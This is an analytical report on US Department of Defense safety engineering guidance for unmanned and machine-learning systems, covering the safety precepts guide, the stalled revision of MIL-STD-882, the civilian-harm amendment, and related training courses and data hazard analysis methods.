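A precept is a basic truth or presumption meant to influence how people manage, design and operate a system without dictating a solution. The guide has 9 programmatic precepts (PSP) for the program office, 12 operational precepts (OSP) for the people who use the system, and 15 design precepts (DSP) for its engineers. Under OSP-4, for instance, weapons should be loaded or energized as late as possible.

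Each precept has a clarification table giving its scope, the reason for it, examples and detailed considerations. The table for OSP-4 has no examples or considerations, while the one for DSP-13, on learned behavior, runs to a second page. Some examples are cautionary. In one, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, and the boat went into its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. According to the guide, a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

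### Limits on machines that learn

Safety engineers normally list the states a system can be in, the modes in which people operate it, and the transitions between them. The state "weapons armed" is safe during an attack but unsafe in storage. A machine that learns may create new states, or even new modes, after the engineers have finished their list.

The department's main safeguard is the deterministic checkpoint, a point at which a person or a program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can stop it. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify a checkpoint built from it even when they can't verify the autonomous software. The checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, compares the resulting plan with preset bounds, and authorizes the plan if it is within them. If an operator has to approve each action, the checkpoint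 sends the operator the plan and the result of the comparison for a go or no-go decision.

The guide's example comes from ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft. A safety monitor checks a complex function that nobody has fully verified, and a simpler, trusted recovery function can take over to keep the aircraft within bounds.

The Department of Defense recommends limiting any safety-significant autonomous function according to its risk. An operator may have to authorize the function or watch it run. The program may also restrict how long it runs, where it runs, and how far it can influence the vehicle's motion. If no operator can authorize or watch the function, the program should consider checkpoints, especially if machine learning performs it.

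Learning during use creates a further difficulty because the machine may change behavior that testers have already validated. The department therefore proposes a learning mode that people can switch on and off. When the mode is on, the vehicle can act on new decision logic immediately. When it is off, the vehicle must use the logic it had when the mission began, though it may still develop new logic and store it for engineers to test later.

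The guide is inconsistent about whether a vehicle may use newly learned behavior before it is validated. One passage states that the vehicle must not be able to. A few paragraphs later, the choice depends on weighing the value of unvalidated logic to the mission against its risks, including safety risks. DSP-13 narrows the conflict because it restricts only behavior that affects safety, so a vehicle could learn a better way to search for a radio signal but not a new way to avoid people. The conflict remains for behavior that affects safety, because the passage about weighing risks covers that too. The guide also suggests validating new behavior in real time, during the mission, but gives no method for it.

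Managed machine learning, as the guide calls it, addresses two side effects of learning. Learning a new behavior can alter an old one that has already passed its tests, and identical machines can come to behave differently if one of them keeps learning. The guide advises designers to isolate the learning function, so that switching it off leaves the validated behavior intact, and to consider copying validated changes to every machine of the type.

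Most of this advice suits a machine that learns in the field. The department acknowledges, however, that training before use takes the overwhelming majority of the computing in modern machine learning, and it expects this to continue for the foreseeable future. The image classifier in a munition's seeker would normally have fixed weights, so it would have no learning mode to switch off. For such a component, the advice on learning amounts to validating it before use, but the department considers an accepted process for verifying and validating AI to be outside the guide's scope.

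### Four precepts applied to a supply truck

Suppose an unarmed truck carries supplies along dirt roads with nobody aboard. One trained network finds pedestrians in camera images and another plans the path. An operator in a following vehicle can take over.

PSP-9 asks the program office to ensure that software with unpredictable, nondeterministic behavior is employed safely. The office would study how the path planner behaves on the roads it will meet, estimate the risk from the range of that behavior, and add a conventional check. The table's own example is a stability check that keeps an autonomous ground vehicle from rolling over. On flat ground, a simple version would accept a turn only if

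v² ÷ r < g × t ÷ 2h

where v is the speed, r the radius of the turn, g the acceleration of gravity, t the distance between the left and right wheels, and h the height of the center of gravity. If t is 2 meters and h is 1.25 meters, the truck starts to tip in a 20-meter turn at about 12.5 meters per second, or 28 miles per hour. The program would set a lower limit to allow for slopes and shifting cargo. The check works no matter why the network chose the turn.

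DSP-9 calls for physical and functional partitioning of safety-significant software. The stability check would run as separate software on a different processor from the planner, so a crash or corrupted memory in the planner would not disable the check.

The pedestrian detector is much harder to bound, because no formula defines what a person looks like. Engineers could add a laser scanner that stops the truck for any solid object in its path. The scanner would catch many of the people the detector misses, but it would also stop the truck for tall grass, and a stationary truck is an easy target. Relying on the operator also has limits, because a truck moving at 10 meters per second travels 30 meters in the three seconds the operator takes to react. The guide's examples under OSP-1 include having enough time to regain control after civilians wander into a robotic convoy.

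After a winter of missed detections, the developers retrain the truck's detector on pictures taken in snow. Under DSP-13, the truck should not use the new version for anything that affects safety until they have validated it. The table calls for the level-of-rigor analysis and testing that goes with the function's software criticality index, with no reduction for using AI. Because hitting a pedestrian could be catastrophic, the index may be 1. If it is, the tasks include the code analysis that Nagy and Sivapragasam thought engineers would probably find impossible for a trained function, so the precept relies on an existing method where the engineer most needs a new one.

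DSP-13's table gives useful advice on what to do around those tasks. It recommends a detailed functional hazard analysis before a program adds AI, so that engineers can confine learned behavior within conditions they can define and verify. It also calls for checking the data used to set up the system, and warns that testers may miss a bias because they don't know to look for it. The table is too optimistic in claiming that confidence limits can avoid unwanted outcomes if any prediction outside the limits is rejected and referred to a person. If a detector classifies a crouching soldier as a rock with 99 percent confidence, the prediction falls within the limits and is not referred.

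Under OSP-11, the operator should be able to disable learning mode. This matters only if the truck adapts as it drives, perhaps by adjusting its braking to mud. The operator could switch learning off before entering a village. The truck is not allowed to use new logic when learning is off, so its braking would presumably revert to how it worked at the start of the mission, possibly while the truck is still on the same mud. That change could be dangerous, so the engineers would also have to analyze it under DSP-7, which covers safe changes of mode.

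### What changed between the editions

| | 2007 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Precepts | 6 programmatic, 5 operational, 19 design | 9 programmatic, 12 operational, 15 design |
| Learning | No precept | Operator can disable it (OSP-11); validation before use in safety functions (DSP-13) |
| Safety-critical software | Only required and intended functionality | Partitioned from other software |
| Who is in charge | An "authorized entity", which may be a person or a machine | A human commander, who may assign control to a person or to software |
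| Choice of targets | No precept | Only targets that an authorized human has predefined |
| Wording | "Shall" in 28 of 30 precepts | "Should" in all 36 |

The 2007 guide mentioned artificial intelligence only in its glossary. The Department of Defense foresaw that control might pass entirely to the machine and worried about crews loading new software in the field, but it assumed that people would write that software.

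The changes to DSP-9 show how far the assumption had shifted. The old version targeted dead code, meaning instructions left in a program that no longer serve a purpose. Its example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with reused software that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. A neural network developer could hardly show that the network's weights comply with the old rule. The 2021 version allows for such software on board and is meant to contain it. This is realistic, but it gives up a sound rule for ordinary code, which programs now have to find in the level-of-rigor tasks.

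The 2007 definition of an unmanned system excluded missiles. The 2021 definition does not, and it covers any system that can operate partly or fully independently of human control within set limits, which seems broad enough to include the munition with the trained seeker. Under DSP-14, the munition could then attack only targets that a human had predefined. A commander can predefine "tanks in this valley", but neither that restriction nor the munition's position check would stop the classifier from mislabeling a bus there as a tank.

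The 2021 guide is firmer about human authority than the earlier edition, though not uniformly. Under PSP-5, the machine should never override a human request to regain control. OSP-9 and OSP-10, on taking control and aborting the mission, apply only where "appropriate and feasible". This exception makes sense for a submarine out of radio contact, but a program manager could stretch it to cover a control link that was merely expensive.

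### What the guide obliges a program to do

The guide adds detail to the tasks in MIL-STD-882E and does not change any law or policy, including the department's directive on autonomous weapons. It sets no requirements for how to test, evaluate, verify or validate a system. Programs should record which precepts they follow and give an engineering reason for each departure. If a departure adds risk, the official responsible for accepting risk should review and approve the departure.

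A precept can still become binding, because the Department of Defense expects program offices to write the applicable ones into contracts and specifications as requirements, which a contractor would then have to meet. The program settles its departures from the precepts at the first major review and is assessed against that tailored set at later reviews. A safety engineer who gets DSP-13 into the specification at the start is therefore in a much stronger position than one who raises it after the vehicle is built.

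The engineer can use the precepts to decide which software must run separately, what happens when the truck's radio link fails, who can turn learning on, and when a retrained network may go into service. These decisions concern architecture and authority, so a reviewer can check them without understanding the network.

The engineer can't tell from the guide whether the pedestrian detector is good enough, because no precept gives an acceptable miss rate, a number of trials or a test of whether the training data resemble the roads where it will be used. A chart in the guide rates highly complex AI as only "partially verifiable" and marks the most autonomous systems "TBD". The guide also predicts that existing analysis techniques will probably become insufficient for autonomous functions, which could leave a program unable to certify its software. It offers checkpoints and bounds to reduce the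 risk in the meantime, but acknowledges that these will not prevent every failure.

The wording of PSP-9 also leaves a gap. The guide describes nondeterministic software as software that can give different answers when it runs the same scenario again. A network with fixed weights generally gives the same answer to the same picture. A contractor could therefore argue that PSP-9 does not apply to such a network, even though nobody can predict its answer to a new picture. The precept's table supports the broader reading because it discusses AI systems that make decisions from insufficient or conflicting information, but the precept itself should have said "unpredictable or nondeterministic".

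### The planned manual

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering*, listed a "UxS [unmanned systems] Safety Engineering Precepts Guide / Manual" among the department's policy efforts in October 2024. A manual would probably carry more weight than a guide, because the department uses manuals to set procedures. No manual or third edition has turned up in public, although one could be in draft or under restricted distribution. The 2021 edition therefore appears to be current.

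In July 2026, the memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* moved responsibility for developing, buying and fielding all unmanned and autonomous systems to one manager, who reports to the deputy secretary. The research and engineering office, which co-issued the guide, provides administrative support. McNabb (2026), in *Department of War Creates Central Office to Oversee U.S. Military Unmanned Systems*, reported that the manager's remit includes standards. That could let the manager make the guide's precepts a common requirement, but the memorandum's stated priority is speed, and it is not yet clear whether the new office will adopt the precepts.

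## The revision of MIL-STD-882

Each program can choose whether to follow the Navy's fourteen tasks and the precepts for unmanned systems. Contracts in every service cite MIL-STD-882E, so rules for trained software would apply much more widely if the standard included them. The department has rewritten the standard five times since 1969. Going by the dates in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), each earlier edition lasted between about seven and twelve years. The current edition dates from May 2012 and is in its fifteenth year.

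### The Air Force draft of January 2021

In January 2021 the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, drafted a revision F of MIL-STD-882 that covered machine learning. Green (2023) described the draft in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, presented at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an industry group. Green worked at the Navy's surface warfare center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and expressed only personal views.

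The drafters wrote in their cover letter that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and that this assumption no longer held. Machine learning was spreading through military systems, and they called the standard's guidance on it "woefully lacking".

The draft brought machine learning into the standard's process for assuring software and defined some safety tasks for contractors, though Green does not list them. It also named a new AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index, but both were unfinished, as was the level of rigor for AI. If the new index was meant to work like the existing one, a program could not have used it to determine what work to do until somebody wrote the level-of-rigor tasks.

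It is also unclear what a separate matrix should rank. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no reason to rate severity or software control differently for a trained function, so an AI matrix would need some other quantity, perhaps how much of the function's behavior engineers can verify. It seems simpler to keep the old index and write different tasks for trained functions, as the Navy team was doing in the same months. The idea of a special index has survived, however. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, include an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index" in the outline of a training course, though they do not connect it with the draft.

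The cover letter's emphasis on determinism was also a weakness, because a revision aimed at nondeterministic software could have missed a classifier with fixed weights. The wording of PSP-9 had the same problem.

### The working group and its votes

On February 10, 2021, the Defense Standardization Executive, who runs the department's standards program, decided to charter a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. The executive consulted the Defense Standardization Council, a senior body that oversees the program. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) and *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) both recount the group's founding, but neither mentions the Air Force draft. The draft and the decision to charter the group came weeks apart, but nothing published shows that one led to the other.

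The executive approved the charter on September 17, 2021, and the group first met on October 27. The members had to consider whether the department needed its own system safety standard. They could recommend canceling MIL-STD-882E in favor of an outside standard, replacing parts of it with references to outside standards, or revising it. They would draft a revision only if they found that the standard needed one.

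Two Pentagon offices co-chair the group, one responsible for environment and energy resilience and the other for specialty engineering. The members come from the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force, Missile Defense Agency, the department's explosives safety board and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Each voting member appoints non-voting members to a technical working group, which the Air Force and Navy lead. The working group does the analysis and makes recommendations, the voting members accept or reject them, and the Defense Standardization Council decides what happens to the standard.

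The technical group takes advice from specialist bodies, including the joint software safety authorities, the Joint Weapon Safety Working Group and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The last of these, the Pentagon's AI office, therefore seems to advise the group without voting. Neither account of the group makes clear how large a majority a proposal needs. In October 2024, three years after the first meeting, DeLuca and Vega reported that the members had a draft of their rules for review and voting.

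### The search for an outside standard

Federal law requires agencies to use standards from non-government bodies when this is lawful and practical. The department's standardization manual adds that officials must first consider adopting such a standard, or helping to revise or develop one. The working group therefore spent its first year looking for a replacement for MIL-STD-882. By September 2022 it had identified 31 candidates and settled on ten core elements, all of which a replacement had to meet.

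Only GEIA-STD-0010 Revision A, from the engineering society SAE International, seemed a viable candidate. The technical group examined it between October and December 2022. Hales gives the ten elements and the main findings.

| What a replacement had to do | Finding on GEIA-STD-0010A |
|---|---|
| Address hazard analysis of hardware, software and people | Too little guidance |
| Apply to any type of defense system | None reported |
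| Fit the department's way of assessing risk, including formal acceptance | No mandatory matrix, and no duty to get approval before exposing people to a hazard |
| Set criteria and data requirements for tracking hazards | Criteria insufficient |
| Explain the process in clear steps | Similar to MIL-STD-882E |
| Rank the ways of reducing a hazard by preference | None reported |
| Build system safety into development | None reported |
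| Let the department take part in updates and add its own guidance | Department staff took part, but their right to add guidance was unclear |
| Have a license agreement in place | None, so users must buy it |
| Be binding in a contract as written | Not binding |

The technical group rejected the SAE standard, and the voting members agreed that December. The decision was sound on the group's own terms, because the American system centers on risk acceptance. A standard that lets a program expose a crew to a hazard before anyone signs to accept the risk would have weakened that system.

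None of the ten elements mentions machine learning, training data or autonomy. A candidate could have met all ten without addressing neural networks, or failed for lack of a license despite excellent guidance on them. The group was looking for something that could do MIL-STD-882E's existing job, so its test was reasonable for choosing a replacement but poorly suited to finding help with a new problem such as machine learning.

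While the search went on, the department reaffirmed the existing standard. Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022) records a one-page validation notice of February 10, 2022, which confirms that the standard is still fit to use in contracts. The notice came thirteen months after the Air Force drafters sent out their cover letter. The two judgments are compatible, since a standard can serve most programs well and still have nothing useful for some.

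The council was not satisfied that the search had met the legal duty. After a briefing on March 2, 2023, it told the working group to send standards bodies a formal request for information and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. In April the group heard from representatives of the International Electrotechnical Commission about IEC 63187-1, which covers the safety of complex defense systems. The draft request had nine items and included the question of whether a body could write a new standard, revise an old one or add an annex for the department. Hales expected to allow 30 days for replies. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega still listed the request as "to be released".

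Companies can use outside standards without waiting for the revision. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car industry's functional safety standard alongside the military one, on the grounds that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on how to reduce risks of each rating. This helps with ordinary vehicle software but less with a pedestrian detector, because ISO 26262 also assumes that engineers specify what the software should do.

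### Change 1 and civilian harm

The department has amended MIL-STD-882E once, to help protect civilians. In August 2022 the secretary of defense approved an action plan on civilian harm. The plan required an update to the standard by the end of September 2023 so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features that limit harm. The plan's examples were rendering a weapon safe, aborting an attack after launch and adjusting the explosive yield.

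The Air Force, which maintains the standard, finished a draft in June 2023. Comments arrived by July 14, the Air Force resolved them in August, and the department issued Change 1 on September 27, three days before the deadline.

Hales and *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describe the same three additions. The foreword now commits the department to reducing the risk of civilian harm. A new definition of civilian harm covers death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects and, where practicable, to the services civilian life depends on. The paragraph on identifying a system's requirements now includes civilian harm requirements as an example, alongside older examples such as munitions that resist accidental detonation. Hales also lists smaller changes, including firmer contract language in the general requirements.

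None of these changes deals with AI or autonomy. Three weeks after Change 1 came out, Green told the NDIA conference that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning. The standard does use the word "autonomous" as the name of software control category 1, but there it describes how much the software controls, regardless of how developers built it.

Change 1 still helps a program with a trained seeker. An engineer who wants "shall not select an ambulance" in the specification can now cite a paragraph that directs the program to identify civilian harm requirements and pass them down to subcontractors. An abort command sent after launch would also limit the damage from a wrong choice of target, even if no one understands the network. But Change 1 does not help the engineer prove that the classifier meets the requirement.

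The action plan included an objective on target misidentification, the failure that makes a seeker's classifier dangerous. But Change 1 came from a different objective, on knowledge of the civilian environment and ways to reduce harm, and did not address misidentification.

### The 62 gaps

The technical group began listing the standard's gaps on May 31, 2023, and expected to rank them within two or three months. By October 2024 it had compiled 62 gaps, each with a priority and a broad corrective action. The group had scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 for the voting members to discuss the gaps and their priorities, but not to evaluate whether the proposed corrections were right.

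DeLuca and Vega give the total but not the list, so nobody outside the process can tell how many of the 62 concern machine learning or how high they rank. Some very probably do. Green reported possible updates that were under discussion in August 2023, while the gap analysis was running:

- an enhanced functional hazard analysis
- a level-of-rigor task for AI
- a plan for managing safety data
- a handbook on machine learning
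- hazard analysis tasks modified to include AI

Green also listed new analyses of the data, including a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers normally use this method on hardware, tracing the consequences of each way a part can fail. For a seeker's training set, they might suppose that someone labeled ambulances as trucks, or that the set has no pictures taken in snow, and then work out which mishap could follow. This would subject the data to the kind of review that MIL-STD-882E now requires for written requirements. It would also require people who understand machine learning, and Green named the safety workforce's weak understanding of it as a problem.

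If the working group recommended keeping the standard and the council approved, the Air Force would prepare and publish revision F in increments. The department would then determine the next increment, revision G. Under this plan, agreed changes would not have to wait for disputed ones. A simple AI task could appear early in F, or the whole subject of machine learning could be postponed to G because the services find it hard to agree on.

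The plan also shows that the 2021 draft had settled little. Air Force Materiel Command wrote that draft of revision F, but almost three years later, in October 2023, Hales's chart of the work ahead still called for the technical group to submit an "initial draft".

### The position at the end of 2026

No revision F has appeared in public, nor has any outcome of the six meetings or the request to standards bodies. The department may be circulating a draft inside the government. The standard for a program signing a contract in December 2026 is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. Document Center's sales listing, *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* (2023), gives this as the current edition.

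On May 1, 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a mandatory safety supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs wind tunnels and engine test cells. The supplement still cites "MIL-STD-882E (C1)" throughout, although the headquarters of Arnold's parent command, Air Force Materiel Command, had drafted revision F more than five years earlier.

The supplement also shows that a local organization can set stricter rules without a new standard. Arnold has its own software matrix, with control categories A to E in place of 1 to 5, and it treats a Serious software risk as High, so moving a function from index 1 to index 2 would not lower the rank of the official who signs for unfinished tasks. Arnold also limits the credit for human checks. Its safety office puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between one in a thousand and one in ten, so a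 major safeguard that depends on a person cannot bring the rated probability of a mishap below level C on Arnold's scale. Other organizations could adopt this rule, which is useful where a program might otherwise rely on an operator watching a screen to make a trained function safe.

*Defense Standardization Program Townhall* (Heaphy, 2026) set out the standards office's plans in August for new procedures, better databases and standards that computers can read. Heaphy, the office's director, did not mention MIL-STD-882, though a talk about procedures would not necessarily cover individual standards. One planned revision is to the manual that requires officials to consider outside standards first. A change to that requirement would change the working group's task, but Heaphy did not say what the revision would contain.

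### The case for going slowly

The standard's own history is the best evidence that slow agreement has some merit. In 2000 the department issued MIL-STD-882D, which stated what a safety program had to achieve and dropped the descriptions of how to do it. According to slides from an earlier NDIA conference, government and industry both saw that users would need supporting guidance, but neither provided enough. Users were also confused about whether they needed approval to put the standard in a contract. An AI criticality index without tasks would have repeated the mistake, because programs would have calculated a number without knowing what work it required.

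The next revision also took years. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) described it as under way in October 2008, and the department published MIL-STD-882E in May 2012. According to other NDIA slides, reviewers of the draft disagreed over definitions, the probability levels and the risk matrix, and wanted clearer software guidance. These disagreements mattered because a shift of one cell in the matrix can change which official has to sign for a risk, and when two services share a weapon, both have to accept the result. If the Air Force had written the matrix alone, the Navy's review board might have ended up using a different one.

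There was also little to standardize in January 2021. The Navy team had not yet presented its fourteen tasks, and nobody had tried anything of the kind on a real weapon. A standard lasts a decade or more, so mistakes made by experimenting in it could persist for years. MIL-STD-882E itself left the details of its software tasks to other documents, and the joint software safety authorities first published their guide to those tasks four years after the standard.

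The services do complete joint revisions of military standards. *MIL-STD-461H*, a review in the trade magazine In Compliance, describes a new edition of the standard on electromagnetic interference, released on April 17, 2026. The Air Force prepares that standard too, with Army, Navy and industry representatives. They review it every five years but need not revise it each time. In May 2026 the Air Force published a new edition of its handbook of airworthiness criteria, which took three years, according to a consultancy's notice, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. Electromagnetic interference is much better understood than neural networks, so the comparison makes the slow process of joint revision look a little better than it would be for machine learning, but it does show that the services can agree.

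### The case against

Waiting for consensus on methods has left each program to choose its own, including untested ones. A program with a trained function can tailor the existing tasks, leave them undone and accept the risk, or borrow from guidance that no contract requires. Two programs with nearly identical classifiers may therefore have to give reviewers quite different evidence, an inconsistency that consensus was supposed to prevent.

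The need for agreement explains only part of the delay. An exercise expected to take two or three months was at the review-meeting stage more than a year later. The request for information, a questionnaire, was still awaiting release after nineteen months. A staff shortage may be part of the reason. Heaphy counted 471 staff looking after 28,041 active standards, or about 60 each, although neither Heaphy nor the working group, in its briefings, blames staffing for the pace.

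Change 1 is the strongest evidence against the slow route. The same keeper, working with the same group, took a finished draft through review and into print in under four months, while the question of replacing the whole standard was still open. The secretary had approved a plan that set a deadline for the civilian harm amendment, and no comparable deadline for machine learning is on record. The comparison is limited because adding a definition and an example is far easier than inventing a test for a neural network. But Change 1 shows that the standard could be amended before the search for a replacement was over.

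The department also had reason to treat the subject as its responsibility. According to DeLuca and Vega, its directive on autonomous weapons requires the under secretary for research and engineering to establish standards and metrics for testing and safety certification. The under secretary's specialty engineering office co-chairs the working group.

There is a good case for requiring consensus on the matrix, the index and any numerical threshold, because mistakes there would spread to every service and last for years. The need for consensus is a much weaker reason to leave machine learning out altogether. Even without a finished AI criticality index, a second change notice of a page or two could have required programs to identify their trained functions, review the training data as they review requirements, and tell the official accepting the risk which level-of-rigor tasks they could not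 meaningfully complete. Reviewers would still have argued over the wording, and "trained function" would have needed a tighter definition than the Navy team's.

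## The joint machine-learning guidance, the course built on it and the System Safety Society

By October 2024 the Department of Defense had a course on judging the safety of trained functions, although MIL-STD-882E still had no guidance on machine learning. The course, ENG 1410, is an online introduction to AI system safety engineering from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the people who develop and buy the department's equipment.

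DeLuca and Vega name four foundations for the course: the standard, the department's acquisition framework, the safety work that programs already do in each phase of a system's life, and "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". Neither the standard nor the acquisition framework has tasks for trained software, so whatever students learn about such tasks very probably comes from this guidance.

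### Guidance without a public text

DeLuca and Vega give the title of the guidance but no author, date or revision number. They also list a "Joint AI SS [system safety] Working Group" among their office's collaborations. That group is the most likely author, although they do not say it wrote the guidance. The joint software safety authorities, who wrote the equivalent guide for ordinary software, could also have written it.

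The working group is almost as obscure as the document. No charter or membership list appears to be public. The Department of Defense's system safety website describes the Joint Weapon Safety Working Group and a roundtable with industry, but no AI group. DeLuca and Vega's briefing on MIL-STD-882E does not include it among the specialist bodies that advise the standards working group. Some people may belong to both the AI group and the standards working group, but the AI group has no formal way to influence the standard.

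Joint guidance incorporated the Navy's fourteen tasks, probably in this document. ENG 1410 has a lesson on "AI Level of Rigor" tasks, and in October 2023 Green summarized the Navy's tasks just before turning to the DAU course. But "level of rigor" is also a common term in military software safety, so the shared wording is weak evidence. No public slide shows which of the fourteen tasks the joint version kept, changed or dropped.

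The text of the joint guidance is either restricted or unpublished. The best clue comes from the Navy slides of September 2024, which Lange and colleagues cleared for public release. The slide with the table of tasks also carries a second marking, Distribution Statement F, which bars anyone from passing the material on unless the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific's leadership or a higher authority directs it. Nagy had shown all fourteen tasks in public two years earlier, so the later table may contain revised tasks, or somebody may just have been cautious. The marking applies to the Navy's table, however, and outsiders cannot tell what marking the joint guidance has.

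The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities released their 2018 guide for ordinary software to the public, and the International System Safety Society keeps a copy on its website, so a small contractor can read it before bidding. The same contractor would have to ask a program office for the machine-learning guidance or guess its contents from slides.

There may be a good reason for secrecy if the joint version describes how to fool a weapon's classifier. Nothing in the public version of the tasks is that sensitive. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the method. Readers can find the flaws in Nagy's alignment test, for example, only because he published the procedure.

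### What ENG 1410 covers

The department designed the course for early- and mid-career engineers. They should already know how to plan a software safety program and how a functional hazard analysis works. The course has four modules and 17 lessons.

| Module | Subjects of the lessons |
|---|---|
| 1. AI in the acquisition life cycle | Terms, including neural networks and large language models; policies and standards; how AI development differs from other development; how AI contributes to hazards and mishaps; the criticality index; matching AI development to acquisition phases |
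| 2. AI and data in technology development | How safety requirements affect the choice of features, algorithms and data; choosing an algorithm and training a model; why data matter to safety; keeping data sets for safety trends, reliability and maintenance |
| 3. Development and testing | Tools and roles; measuring performance; data for safety-significant uses; managing data over their lifetime |
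| 4. Hazards and risks | Reducing risks assigned to an AI component; evidence for level-of-rigor tasks; using AI to help with safety analyses |

Four of the lessons deal mainly with data, which is a sensible share.

The fifth lesson of module 1 covers the AI criticality index, whose name resembles that of an unfinished index in the Air Force's 2021 draft. DeLuca and Vega don't give a scale, matrix or formula for it. A student would presumably rate the classifier in a munition's seeker, look up the tasks for that rating, and later learn in module 4 how to check that the developer had done them.

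If the index combines only severity and software control, it is the old index under a new name. If it also reflects how well engineers can inspect the function, a small decision tree would need less work than a neural network doing the same job, but developers would have an incentive to exaggerate how easy their model is to understand.

In a module 4 lesson, students must identify evidence that the tasks are "completed and satisfied", which are separate conditions. Suppose a developer counts how often the classifier confuses one kind of vehicle with another, as the Navy's tenth task requires, and finds that it labels one ambulance in 20 as a truck. The developer has completed the task, but nobody can decide whether the result satisfies it without a limit on such errors, and the Navy's tasks include none. Unless the joint guidance added limits, a graduate of the course could confirm that the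 evidence exists but not that it is good enough.

Even finding the evidence may be difficult, because the confusion count is one of the Navy tasks with no contract document attached. An engineer who wants the result would have to decide what the contractor should deliver and write that into the contract early.

The course's learning objectives are for students to describe, identify or recognize things, not to carry out an analysis. That is reasonable for an introduction, but it does not prepare students to judge a weapon's safety evidence on their own.

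### The second course

The department planned a more advanced course for people who had finished ENG 1410, with detailed instructions for evaluating AI functions. Its five modules and 16 lessons would teach students to apply policy to typical AI projects, assign roles across the life cycle, include AI in hazard analyses and risk assessments, write the AI portions of a safety data package, and determine the main safety attributes of emerging AI. The lessons on the safety data package may prove the most useful, because a safety review board reads that package before deciding on a weapon.

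In October 2024 a team was still writing and reviewing the first four modules. DeLuca and Vega reported no progress on the fifth and gave no opening date. No public source shows that the course has opened since. DAU is now the Warfighting Acquisition University. It releases the parts of a credential as they become ready, according to the Department of Defense newsletter *Monthly HAWT Wash* (2026). If the AI course belongs to a credential, parts of it could therefore appear before the whole.

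The department also had too few courses to teach the hazard analysis students need before taking ENG 1410, the AI safety course. In October 2024, a course on software system safety was still in progress, and a course on the basics of system safety engineering was an unfunded request for fiscal year 2025. DAU did offer an older introduction, *CLE 009 System Safety in Systems Engineering*, but it approaches the subject through environmental protection and occupational health.

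### Teaching a method before the standard contains it

The department had good reasons not to wait for revision F. Green reported in 2023 that programs were adding machine learning to systems at every stage of development, and that the safety workforce did not understand the technology well. MIL-STD-882E already requires programs to identify hazards whatever their cause, so an engineer who has learned to ask about training data can do so under the current standard. A university can also correct a lesson much faster than the services can agree on a new matrix.

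If a graduate tries to use the new index under a contract that cites only MIL-STD-882E, the contractor can refuse to calculate it or charge extra. The program office can avoid this by putting the index and its tasks in the contract, but it then has to give the contractor a text that may be restricted. Colleagues who have not taken the course may also read "index 2" as the software criticality index, which already has its own list of tasks.

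A course can also settle questions before the services agree on them. The standards working group's voting members would have to approve an AI index before it could enter revision F. If many engineers have learned one version by then, their familiarity becomes an argument for adopting it, even if no one has tried it on a weapon. If the members choose a different version, those engineers will have to learn the new one.

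On balance, teaching the method early was the better choice, because an engineer with a provisional method is more likely to notice a gap in the data than one without. The case for teaching it early would be much stronger if the department published the guidance, so that contractors and other services could test the method before it became a habit.

### The society's roundtables

Industry, as well as the government, complained about training. The International System Safety Society, a nonprofit association of safety professionals, hosted a roundtable between government and industry at its 2022 conference in Cincinnati. Participants listed 26 "pain points", which were then sent out for comment. A second roundtable, at the 2023 summit in Portland, Oregon, chose the top four. One was the lack of DAU system safety training across the department and industry.

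DeLuca and Vega do not name the other three, so it is unclear whether machine learning was among them. The complaint they report was about system safety training in general. ENG 1410 addresses only part of it, and the unfunded basics course would have addressed it more directly. The roundtable also can't have been the only reason for the AI course, because DeLuca and Vega were already giving a talk on AI training for safety engineers on August 23, 2023, apparently at the same summit.

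The society has no power over weapon programs. It is useful as a place where officials and contractors meet, and it still had that role in 2026. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War* (Mutuel, 2026) describes a half-day session at that August's summit on what developers should expect from the joint software safety authorities' technical review panel, with presenters from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The society has no publicly known AI guidance or standing AI committee.

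### Hazard analysis for a data set

The society's most substantial contribution on machine learning is a method for examining training data. Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert spoke about it on the same day as DeLuca and Vega. Their article appeared that summer in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), an issue of the society's peer-reviewed Journal of System Safety.

Carter and colleagues propose two further kinds of assurance to make up for the detailed requirements and traceability that engineers lose with a trained function. Data assurance means showing that the data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. Learning assurance means showing that the trained model performs as intended on new inputs.

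Their main tool for the data is the failure modes and effects analysis that Green listed among possible new analyses. They want engineers to perform it before anyone collects the data. Engineers start with the system's functional hazard analysis, the data requirements and the plan for obtaining the data, then work through each attribute, source and signal.

If the planned data for the munition's classifier included no snow-covered ambulances, for instance, the engineers could collect or simulate images of them, or add a requirement that the munition not be used in snow. They would report any remaining gap to the certification authority. Reporting the gap fits MIL-STD-882E well, because the official who accepts the risk would see what the training data lacked.

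Unlike Nagy's alignment test, this approach emphasizes a rare case, such as a half-hidden ambulance, because of what happens if the classifier misses it. Carter and colleagues still include Nagy's test among several statistical checks that a developer might run on the finished data set, alongside the hazard analysis.

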